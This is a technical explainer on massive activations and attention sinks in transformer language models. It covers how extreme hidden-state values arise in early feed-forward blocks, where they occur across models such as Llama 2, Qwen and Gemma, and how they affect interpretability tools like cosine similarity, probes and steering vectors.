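# Massive activations and attention sinks: extreme hidden states at particular token positions

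## Background: hidden states, attention and concept directions

A transformer language model turns each piece of its input text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. In most models, a few of these numbers grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, mainly at the first position of the text and at some punctuation marks. Sun, Chen and colleagues called these numbers massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). The positions that hold them usually also receive a large share of the model's attention, whatever word is there, and researchers call such positions attention sinks. Both matter for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because common interpretability tools compare, average and add these vectors.

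### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or special markers. Many models put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which is a special marker, in front of every input. Full stops, commas and newlines that separate pieces of text are delimiter tokens. An embedding table gives each token a starting vector with $d$ entries, where $d$ is the same for all tokens. The version of GPT-2 examined in *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) has 12 layers and a $d$ of 768.

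Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on every position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the vector for a token after layer $L$ is

$$\mathbf{h}_L = \mathbf{h}_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{attn}_\ell + \mathrm{ffn}_\ell \right),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the two blocks at that position. The vector $\mathbf{h}_L$ is the token's hidden state after layer $L$, and the running sum is the residual stream. If a toy model with $d = 2$ starts from the embedding (1, 0), and the first attention block adds (0, 2) and the first feed-forward block (1, −1), the hidden state after layer 1 is (2, 1). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability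 research, treat this additive form as central to the field, since it lets an analyst split a model's computation into the contributions of single components. It also means that a large number, once a block has written it into the stream, stays there until a later block writes its opposite.

In the term "massive activation", "activation" means a single number in a hidden state, but papers on steering often use "activations" for the whole vector.

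In its classic form the feed-forward block multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each entry of the result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The Llama family of models, whose design Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, take as their reference because many later open models followed it, uses a variant with three matrices:

$$\mathrm{ffn}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = W_{\text{down}} \left( \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}} \tilde{\mathbf{h}}) \odot (W_{\text{up}} \tilde{\mathbf{h}}) \right).$$

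The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU is a smooth function that is near zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The block applies two linear maps to the same vector, passes one of the results through SiLU, multiplies it by the other, and maps the product back to $d$ entries.

The tilde marks a normalised input. Early transformers normalised the output of each block, whereas modern ones rescale the hidden state before each block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. The usual rescaling today is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of an older procedure, LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries before it rescales them, and RMSNorm leaves the subtraction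 out:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{d}\, \frac{\mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|}, \qquad \|\mathbf{h}\| = \sqrt{h_1^2 + \dots + h_d^2}.$$

Models also multiply each entry by a learned scale, but the formula omits it because the next weight matrix can absorb it. The formula rescales every vector to length $\sqrt{d}$ and preserves only its direction. With $d = 4$, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) stays the same, and doubling or halving all four entries beforehand gives the same output. The vector (1, 1, 1, 100) becomes roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2.00), with the other entries close to zero because the large one accounts for nearly all of the length.

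Normalisation applies only to the copy of the residual stream that enters a block. The residual stream keeps its original length, and analysts normally store and study this unnormalised version. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations, reasoning that for a fixed input it is little more than multiplication by one number. This simplification is convenient for a single token, but the number differs from token to token because it depends on the length of each hidden state.

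### Attention and the causal mask

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. For every token, each head computes three shorter vectors from the normalised hidden state: a query, a key and a value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the query as a request, the key as an address and the value as stored content. The head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$ through a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and turns the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function:

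$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad \mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \mathbf{v}_j.$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The output $\mathbf{o}_i$ is a weighted average of value vectors. Another matrix maps this output back to $d$ entries, and the model adds the results of all heads to the residual stream of token $i$.

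The softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Only the differences between scores matter, so three scores of −5 give weights of one third each, just as three zeros do. A head therefore always assigns a total weight of one to the available tokens, even when none of them is relevant.

A large attention weight does not always mean a large effect, because value vectors differ in length. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5. For this reason, Ferrando and colleagues warn against using attention weights alone to measure how much one token affects another.

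The sums above run only over $j \le i$ because of the causal mask, which adds minus infinity to the score of every token after position $i$ before the softmax, making its weight exactly zero. These models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy that token from the input. The mask is part of the architecture and applies in every head of every layer, in training and in use, so adding text to the end of a prompt doesn't change any earlier hidden states.

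The mask leaves the first token with only one attention score, and a softmax over one score gives a weight of one. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) show in *BOS Summary* that the BOS token's attention output in each head is therefore its own value vector. The feed-forward block never mixes positions, so the first hidden state after layer 1 depends only on the first token's embedding and position. The same argument applies at every later layer. If every input opens with the same BOS token, the hidden state at that position is the same vector in every prompt, up to rounding error, so no analysis of it can recover anything about the text that follows. To make the BOS state depend on that text, Zhu and colleagues had to lift the mask for that one token at one layer.

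Some models are trained with BOS always in first position and others are not; *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) includes both kinds. When the input starts with an ordinary word, the first hidden state depends only on that word. The second can depend on the first two tokens, the third on the first three, and so on.

### Directions in the space of hidden states

Much interpretability research treats a hidden state as a point in $d$-dimensional space and looks for directions that represent concepts, such as truth, sentiment or readiness to refuse a request. This approach assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In Barez and colleagues' version, the projection of a hidden state onto a concept's direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the state changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They find good support for some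 concepts working this way and substantial evidence that others do not, and they regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law.

The simplest way to compare two hidden states is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \|\mathbf{v}\|} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

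The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. Timkey and van Schijndel use the right-hand side of the formula to break the cosine into a sum of $d$ contributions, one for each dimension. These contributions can differ greatly in size.

Averaged over many random pairs of tokens, cosine similarity gives a measure of anisotropy, the degree to which hidden states crowd into a narrow range of directions:

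$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \cos(\mathbf{x}_k, \mathbf{y}_k).$$

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) uses this average as a baseline, because a cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of a word means little if random words average 0.99. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) computes the average from 1,000 token pairs per layer, and interprets a low value as well-separated states and a high one as collapse into a narrow cone. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that the result depends heavily on the mean of the data, regardless of how the points are spread around it. For example, the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), changes it to −1.

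Principal component analysis looks at spread instead of angle. Given hidden states $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_n$ with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, the first principal component, or PC1, is the direction of unit length along which they vary most:

$$\mathbf{p}_1 = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{p}\| = 1} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \mathbf{p} \cdot (\mathbf{h}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}) \right)^2.$$

For the four points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the first principal component (PC1) is the horizontal axis, which accounts for 80 percent of the total variance. Analysts report this percentage as a sign of how few dimensions the data occupy. PC1 can also serve as a concept direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes collecting hidden states for paired prompts that differ only in the concept, subtracting within each pair, and taking PC1 of the differences.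 Because variance uses squared distances, a point ten times as far from the mean contributes a hundred times as much.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state. In the common case it is a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{property} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)}},$$

with a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ that the analyst fits on labelled examples while the model itself stays frozen. With $\mathbf{w} = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the hidden state (3, 1) gets a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) lists syntax, factual knowledge and sentiment among the properties that researchers have recovered in this way. An accurate probe establishes that the information is present in the hidden state. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter, which calls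 for an intervention.

The difference of means needs no fitting at all. The analyst averages the hidden states of each class and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|D_+|} \sum_{x \in D_+} \mathbf{h}(x) - \frac{1}{|D_-|} \sum_{x \in D_-} \mathbf{h}(x).$$

Suppose two positive film reviews have hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two negative ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The class means are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and the concept direction is their difference, (3, −1). A new text's score is the dot product of its hidden state with this direction scaled to unit length. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares this score with a full logistic probe on 1,024 dimensions to test whether a single direction captures the separation between prompts that call for reasoning and prompts that call for factual recall.

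A steering vector puts a concept direction to work. While the model runs, the analyst replaces the hidden state at some layer with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v},$$

where the multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the film example, adding $\mathbf{v}$ once to the average negative state (1, 2) yields (4, 1), the average positive one. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) applies the same logic to statements such as the false claim that the Spanish word "fruta" means "goat": it scales a probe's direction so that, by the probe's measure, one addition carries the average false statement to the average true one, and then checks whether the model begins to treat false statements as true. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from pairs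 of prompts that differed only in the final answer letter. To a user who proposed eating nothing but dessert, Llama 2 7B replied with enthusiasm when they added the vector at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2, and advised against the plan when they used −2.

Steering methods differ in the token positions they modify. Panickssery and colleagues read hidden states at the answer letter and add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced an earlier method, activation addition, which takes the difference between the hidden states of a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. According to Panickssery and colleagues, it then adds this difference at the start of the sequence.

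All these tools implicitly assume that hidden states at different positions have broadly similar lengths, with their size spread over many dimensions. Without that assumption, it would not make sense to draw token pairs at random, pool positions in one principal component analysis, weight each state equally in a mean, or use one multiplier everywhere. The assumption fails at the few positions where the hidden state contains massive activations. There, a handful of entries supply almost all of the state's length and direction but carry next to no information about the text. For example, the mean of 99 hidden states of length 1 and one of length 1,000 has a length of about 10 and points almost exactly along the longest vector. A concept direction computed from that mean can therefore reflect one position more than the other 99 together. RMSNorm evens out such differences in length before each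 block of the model, but they remain in the raw residual stream, where an analyst may be working.

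## What massive activations look like and where they occur

Mingjie Sun and colleagues call an activation in the hidden states massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value at that layer, taken over all input tokens and dimensions. They call this definition loose. When they ran short sentences through Llama 2 7B, at most four of the about 40,000 activations in the hidden states after a middle layer qualified. Their figures for three models, each at one layer, follow.

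| Model | Massive activations (absolute value) | Median | Massive dimensions | Massive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first full stop or newline |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264; 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

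Massive activations are much larger than the other entries in a hidden state. In Llama 2 13B, the smaller of the two massive activations has a magnitude of 781, and the next largest entry has a magnitude of 51. In Llama 2 7B, about 99 percent of all entries have magnitudes below 1.1. Massive activations can be positive or negative. Averaged over 100 long texts, the two at the first token of Llama 2 7B are about +2,557 and −1,507, while both in Llama 2 13B are negative. The two in Llama 2 7B alone give the hidden state a length of about 2,970. If the other 4,094 entries all had the median magnitude of 0.2, their combined length would be about 13.

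A model's massive dimensions also tend to become extreme at the same tokens and keep almost fixed ratios to one another, according to Shangwen Sun and colleagues. The figures for Llama 2 7B fit this pattern if the two larger values in the table belong to one token and the two smaller ones to the other, since 2,622 divided by 1,547 is 1.69 and 802 divided by 477 is 1.68. Across the 100 texts, the standard deviation was 5.5 percent of the mean in both dimensions, as expected if a single factor scaled them together. The hidden states of massive tokens therefore point in nearly the same direction, even when one is three times as long as another. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues measured cosines close to 1 between these hidden states just after the extreme values appear, although the same tokens' hidden states had differed just before.

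### Rise, plateau and fall across the layers

In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and shrink in the last two of the 32 layers. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that they also appear abruptly in other models, at layer 4 in Llama 2 13B, layer 2 in Mistral-7B and layer 9 in Llama 2 70B. Before that point, the tokens that will have massive activations have hidden states of ordinary size.

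The plateau arises because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Shangwen Sun and colleagues examined the output of each attention and feed-forward block separately and found that one or two early blocks, which they call step-up blocks, add the extreme values. The step-up block is the feed-forward block of layer 2 in Llama 2 7B and of layer 7 in Qwen3 8B (the next section explains how such a block produces these values). The blocks in between typically add values to the massive dimensions that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than those already there, so the sum hardly changes. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel the extreme values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign, in layer 31 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and in layers 35 and 36 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

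Other models follow the pattern less closely. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) applied the same definition to 18 models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. In Falcon-2-11B, the largest values climb in several steps through the middle layers. In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma 3 models, they keep growing with depth. Owen and colleagues suspect this growth is related to normalisation, since these models normalise the output of each block as well as its input. In Gemma-7B, the largest values jump at the last layer. An analyst who reads hidden states only from the final layer may therefore find no massive activations in one model and the largest ones in another.

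### The first position

To test how much the effect depends on the token itself, Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. The causal mask prevents the first token from attending to later ones, so one test per token covers every text that begins with it. Depending on the model, between 98.4 percent (the two Qwen2.5 models) and 99.9 percent (the two Qwen3 models) of the tokens produced massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

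Qwen3 8B has 106 exceptions among its 151,936 tokens, and Qwen2.5 7B has 2,477 among its 152,064. Most are rare characters from scripts with little text on the internet or in the training data. Their embeddings are close to the values they had before training, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues think training seldom updated these embeddings because the tokens seldom occurred.

This result covers two model families and does not hold for all others. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Owen and colleagues found massive activations when the input began with the BOS token and none when they left it out, so an ordinary word in first position was not enough to produce them. The Gemma 3 models do have massive activations without BOS, but they are much smaller.

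Leaving out BOS also harms Gemma's predictions. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia text, removing BOS raised perplexity from 6.4 to about 311 million in Gemma-7B, from 8.1 to 57 in Gemma-2-2B and from 6.4 to 123 in Gemma-2-9B. Llama 2 7B's perplexity barely changed, at 5.13 with BOS and 5.12 without. The loss of massive activations can't fully explain the increase in Gemma-2-9B, because its perplexity rose only to 7.1 when Owen and colleagues kept BOS and set the massive activations to zero.

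### Later positions and differences between models

Mingjie Sun and colleagues found the three patterns in the table above in other models too. GPT-2 and MPT, like Llama 2 13B, have massive activations only at the first token. Llama 2 7B and its chat version also have them at the first full stop or newline, whichever comes first, but not at later ones. If a text contains neither, only the two massive activations at the first token remain. In Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, as in Mixtral-8x7B, they can also occur at commas and other delimiters, and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "from". The three sizes of Llama 2 show three different patterns, so a model's family does not determine which of its tokens have massive activations.

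In Llama 2 70B, the tokens "0" and "2" have massive activations in some contexts, such as dates and years, but not in others. In Mixtral-8x7B, most of the tokens with massive activations in a 4,096-token text occur early. In Falcon-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, Owen and colleagues also found massive activations at words with plenty of meaning, such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". These cases fit none of the descriptions above.

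Adding a BOS token at the start of the text did not change where massive activations occurred in Llama 2 7B and 13B, but in Mixtral-8x7B some moved from other tokens to BOS. Instruction fine-tuning changed little in the Llama 2 and Mistral models that Mingjie Sun and colleagues compared, except that newline tokens no longer had massive activations in Mixtral-8x7B. The dimensions also seem to survive further training. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations in dimension 2070, which led Sun and colleagues to suggest that Mixtral's developers may have started from Mistral's weights.

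Massive activations vary widely in size between models. The largest values exceed 15,000 in Llama 2 70B. In Gemma 3 they exceed 65,536, the limit of the 16-bit number format many people use to run models, so the computation produces infinities. Owen and colleagues found no activations in OLMo-2-1124-7B that met the definition of massive, although the earlier OLMo-7B-0724 has them.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

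Researchers knew about large values in hidden states before 2024. In 2021 Kovaleva and colleagues described outlier dimensions in models the size of BERT, an early transformer. In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues reported large-valued "outlier features" in bigger language models, which make a model hard to store in low-precision numbers. In a table of a text's hidden states, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, an outlier dimension is a column with large values in most rows, while a massive activation is an enormous value in a single cell.

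Mingjie Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations occur in outlier dimensions. Following Dettmers and colleagues, they called a dimension an outlier if, in over 90 of 100 texts, its values exceeded 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6 percent of the tokens. Llama 2 7B has 10 such dimensions and Llama 2 13B has 25, and none of them has massive activations. They also found a clear example of an outlier dimension in an image model. In one version of the Masked Autoencoder, dimension 927 is large at every position, and no single position stands out.

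Not all researchers separate massive activations from outlier dimensions so sharply. Shangwen Sun and colleagues, for example, credit Dettmers and colleagues with first observing massive activations. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one may not work for the other. Removing the few tokens with massive activations from a data set removes those activations, but every remaining hidden state still has an outlier dimension.

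### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

To test whether massive activations are essential to a model or a harmless by-product, Mingjie Sun and colleagues overwrote them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. In Llama 2 7B, this meant changing four numbers after layer 2.

Setting the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69 to 37 percent, which is no better than guessing. In Llama 2 13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. As a control, zeroing the same number of median-sized entries caused no loss. Replacing each massive activation with its average over 100 other texts left Llama 2 7B's perplexity at 5.47 and its accuracy at 69 percent.

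Together, the two results suggest that a massive activation works like a bias. In a linear layer $\mathbf{y} = W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$, the layer needs the bias $\mathbf{b}$, but $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every input and so carries no information about it. Replacing a massive activation with an average erases any information about the text in its small variations. The predictions did not suffer, so the model needs the large value but not its variations. Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest that this also explains where massive activations occur. The first token is the only one that every other token can attend to, and a full stop or an "and" carries little meaning, so little is lost when the model stores a constant there.

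Zeroing the two dimensions subtracts a constant, but it also enlarges the token's other entries, because RMSNorm then divides the hidden state by a much smaller length. By the rough estimate above, those entries enter the next block about 200 times larger than usual. The collapse therefore reflects how badly the later layers handle an unfamiliar input at the massive tokens, and not only the loss of the two dimensions.

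Owen and colleagues repeated both tests on their larger set of models, with and without BOS. The runs without BOS are the more informative for mean replacement. Because the BOS state never varies, its mean equals the value it replaces, and the test can't fail there. Without BOS, the perplexities on Wikipedia text were:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.22 | 30.21 | 30.21 |
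| OPT-6.7B | 10.97 | 10.98 | 10.97 |
| Phi-4 | 6.06 | 6.18 | 6.05 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.87 | 5.29 | 4.87 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.88 | 117 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.47 | 267 | 9.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 8,115 | 5.12 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.10 | 9,014 | 7.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.00 | 1,800,000 | 4.98 |

The right-hand column supports the idea that massive activations are constant in nearly every model, though Gemma-3-4B shows a small loss. The results of zeroing them vary much more between models. GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B work just as well without them, and Phi-4 loses very little, so a model does not always need its massive activations even when they are constant.

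Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models will break when their massive activations are zeroed. Most of the undamaged models have the classic two-matrix feed-forward block instead of the three-matrix variant used in the Llama family, but Falcon-7B breaks despite having the two-matrix block, and Phi-4 is undamaged despite having the three-matrix one. They also noticed a weak tendency for models to be damaged most when their massive activations rise abruptly, stay flat and then fall abruptly. This may be partly due to the test itself, because zeroing at one early layer removes nearly all of the massive activations if they arise in one step. In a model like Falcon-2-11B, where later layers keep adding to them, the values can partly grow back.

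### A possible link to adversarial robustness

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose that even a constant massive activation might make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer when an attacker alters the input slightly in the most damaging way possible. For language models, they let the attacker alter the token embeddings.

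Their argument concerns networks whose neurons switch on or off. A neuron with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and offset $b$ switches where $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b = 0$, and the distance from an input $\mathbf{x}$ to this boundary is

$$\text{dist} = \frac{|\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b|}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}.$$

With $\mathbf{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 0$, the point (4, −3) lies exactly on the boundary, so an arbitrarily small change can flip the neuron. If the first entry grows to 100, the point is 57.6 away from the boundary. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that one sufficiently large entry keeps the input away from all such boundaries, as long as it dominates the vector and every neuron weights it heavily enough. They define an input's local complexity as the number of boundaries that pass through a small neighbourhood around it.

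The experiments match this prediction. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations raised local complexity from 11.7 to 43.1 and lowered the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 59 to 2 percent. Zeroing four random activations changed neither by much. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, zeroing six of its largest activations had effects in the same direction. In training checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, the largest activations grew at about the time local complexity fell and robustness improved.

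This is limited evidence about cause, because zeroing also cut the Shakespeare model's ordinary accuracy from 63 to 26 percent. Fahradyan and colleagues therefore counted unchanged predictions instead of correct ones, but a model damaged for any reason may change its predictions easily. They also acknowledge that their proof leaves out attention and normalisation. In models that apply RMSNorm before every block, as Llama does, a larger massive activation can't keep pushing the block's input farther from the boundaries.

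Fahradyan and colleagues report large values at every token in their GPT model and in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, which makes these values closer to outlier dimensions than to massive activations in the sense above. Other researchers found massive activations at only a few tokens in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, so both patterns may exist in one model. In a network that Fahradyan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits, different digits even produced large values in different dimensions, so those values were not constant. Fahradyan and colleagues leave to later work whether models such as Llama 2, which have extreme values at just one or two tokens, gain any robustness from those values.

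## How a token acquires massive activations

Massive activations first appear inside a feed-forward block in an early layer. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traced them in Llama-3-8B by recording each vector that the first three layers compute for an initial BOS token. The extreme values were already present in the intermediate state of layer 2's feed-forward block, before the final matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ is applied. Shangwen Sun and colleagues explain how the weights of such a step-up block turn an input of normal length into an extreme output.

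### The step-up block as a quadratic amplifier

Let $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ be the normalised hidden state that enters the step-up block. The block has several thousand intermediate units. If $\mathbf{g}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $w_{ki}$ is the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects unit $i$ to dimension $k$, the output in dimension $k$ is

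$$y_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}})\,(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}}).$$

Shangwen Sun and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through Llama 2 7B and compared the vector that enters the SiLU function with the vector that leaves it. For massive tokens, the direction and length changed little. They therefore replaced $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$, which gives

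$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}})(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^\top U_k \tilde{\mathbf{h}}, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, \mathbf{g}_i \mathbf{u}_i^\top.$$

The input now appears twice in every term, so the output is a quadratic form. Its value depends only on the symmetric part of the matrix, $S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$. Because $S_k$ is symmetric, it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvector contributes its eigenvalue times the squared projection of the input onto it, and the quadratic form is the sum of these contributions.

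In ordinary dimensions of Llama 2 7B, no eigenvalue stands out. In the massive dimensions, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and its eigenvector $\mathbf{s}$ is nearly the same for all of them. Dropping the small terms leaves

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k (\mathbf{s} \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2 = \lambda_k \|\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 \cos^2(\mathbf{s}, \tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2(\mathbf{s}, \tilde{\mathbf{h}}),$$

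because $\mathbf{s}$ has length 1 and RMSNorm gives $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ length $\sqrt{d}$. Shangwen Sun and colleagues print the last expression as $\lambda_k \sqrt{d} \cos(\mathbf{s}, \tilde{\mathbf{h}})$. This appears to be a slip, since it has lost the square and does not equal the line before it. They call $\mathbf{s}$ the trigger direction and the block a directional quadratic amplifier.

The square makes the block very selective. For an input in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine with $\mathbf{s}$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. With $d = 4{,}096$, an input whose cosine with $\mathbf{s}$ is 0.5 produces an output of $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$.

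The formula also explains why the massive dimensions become extreme together. For two of these dimensions, $k$ and $l$, the ratio of their outputs is $\lambda_k / \lambda_l$, whichever token enters the block. In Llama 2 7B this ratio is about 1.7 in absolute value, as the measurements in the previous section showed.

A single intermediate unit can produce such an eigenvalue. If its two rows are parallel, with $\mathbf{g}_i = a\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{u}_i = b\mathbf{s}$, it contributes $w_{ki}\,ab\,(\mathbf{s} \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2$ to dimension $k$. With $a = b = 5$ and $w_{ki} = 2$, the eigenvalue is 50. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found such units, with nearly parallel rows and unusually large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$. They also measured the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of every $U_k$. In Llama 2 7B, this norm is exceptionally large only in the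 massive dimensions, and only in the step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama 3 8B, it is unusually large in dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062, which are that model's massive dimensions.

The quadratic formula gives the same output for $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ and $-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, but the real block does not, because SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs. To acquire a massive activation, a token's $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ must therefore point towards the relevant row of $W_{\text{gate}}$.

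Massive activations also form without this type of block. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models of 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing only the feed-forward design. The largest activation was 3,818 with the usual three-matrix block, 3,369 with the classic two-matrix block, 688 with a single linear map in place of the block, and 637 with extra attention layers in its place. In the last two models, the values built up over several layers, whereas a nonlinear block can produce them in one step.

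### From the step-up block to the step-down block

After the step-up block, the residual stream carries the extreme values through the middle layers. To test its role, Fahradyan and colleagues removed the residual connections from a network. Large activations still emerged in early layers, but they mostly did not persist into later ones.

The step-down block, which cancels these values near the end of the model, is also a feed-forward block in Llama 2 7B, with very large quadratic forms in the massive dimensions. Models differ more in how they cancel the values than in how they create them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues list four step-down blocks in Qwen2.5 14B, spread over layers 45 to 48, but only one in Qwen3 14B, the attention block of the last layer.

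### Why the first token and some delimiters fit the trigger direction

The amplifier has a strong effect only if the incoming state lies close enough to the trigger direction. Because the first token attends only to itself, the whole attention block at that position reduces to

$$\mathrm{attn}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1) = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V\, \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1 = M \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_1,$$

where $M$ is one fixed matrix. A later token instead receives a mixture of value vectors from several tokens, in proportions that depend on the text. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, the fixed map moves first tokens towards $\mathbf{s}$ in every prompt, which is why almost any vocabulary item acquires massive activations in first position but rarely does so later.

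However, a fixed map does not necessarily send different embeddings in the same direction. The identity map, for example, leaves their directions unchanged. The explanation holds only if $M$ and the other early weights give most embeddings a large component along $\mathbf{s}$. The vocabulary test makes this plausible, but it measures the result rather than the effect of $M$ itself.

For delimiters, Shangwen Sun and colleagues point to the learned scale that RMSNorm applies to each dimension. With scales of 2 and 0.5, the two-dimensional states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length after rescaling, but multiplying by the scales turns them into (2.83, 0) and (0, 0.71). A state's output is longer if its large entries are in the dimensions with large scales. The embeddings of full stops and newlines are nearly parallel to the vector of scales, so they are unusually long when they enter the early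 attention blocks. Many heads at these positions then attend mostly to the token itself. The delimiter is then in nearly the same situation as a first token, and the same fixed map can carry it towards $\mathbf{s}$.

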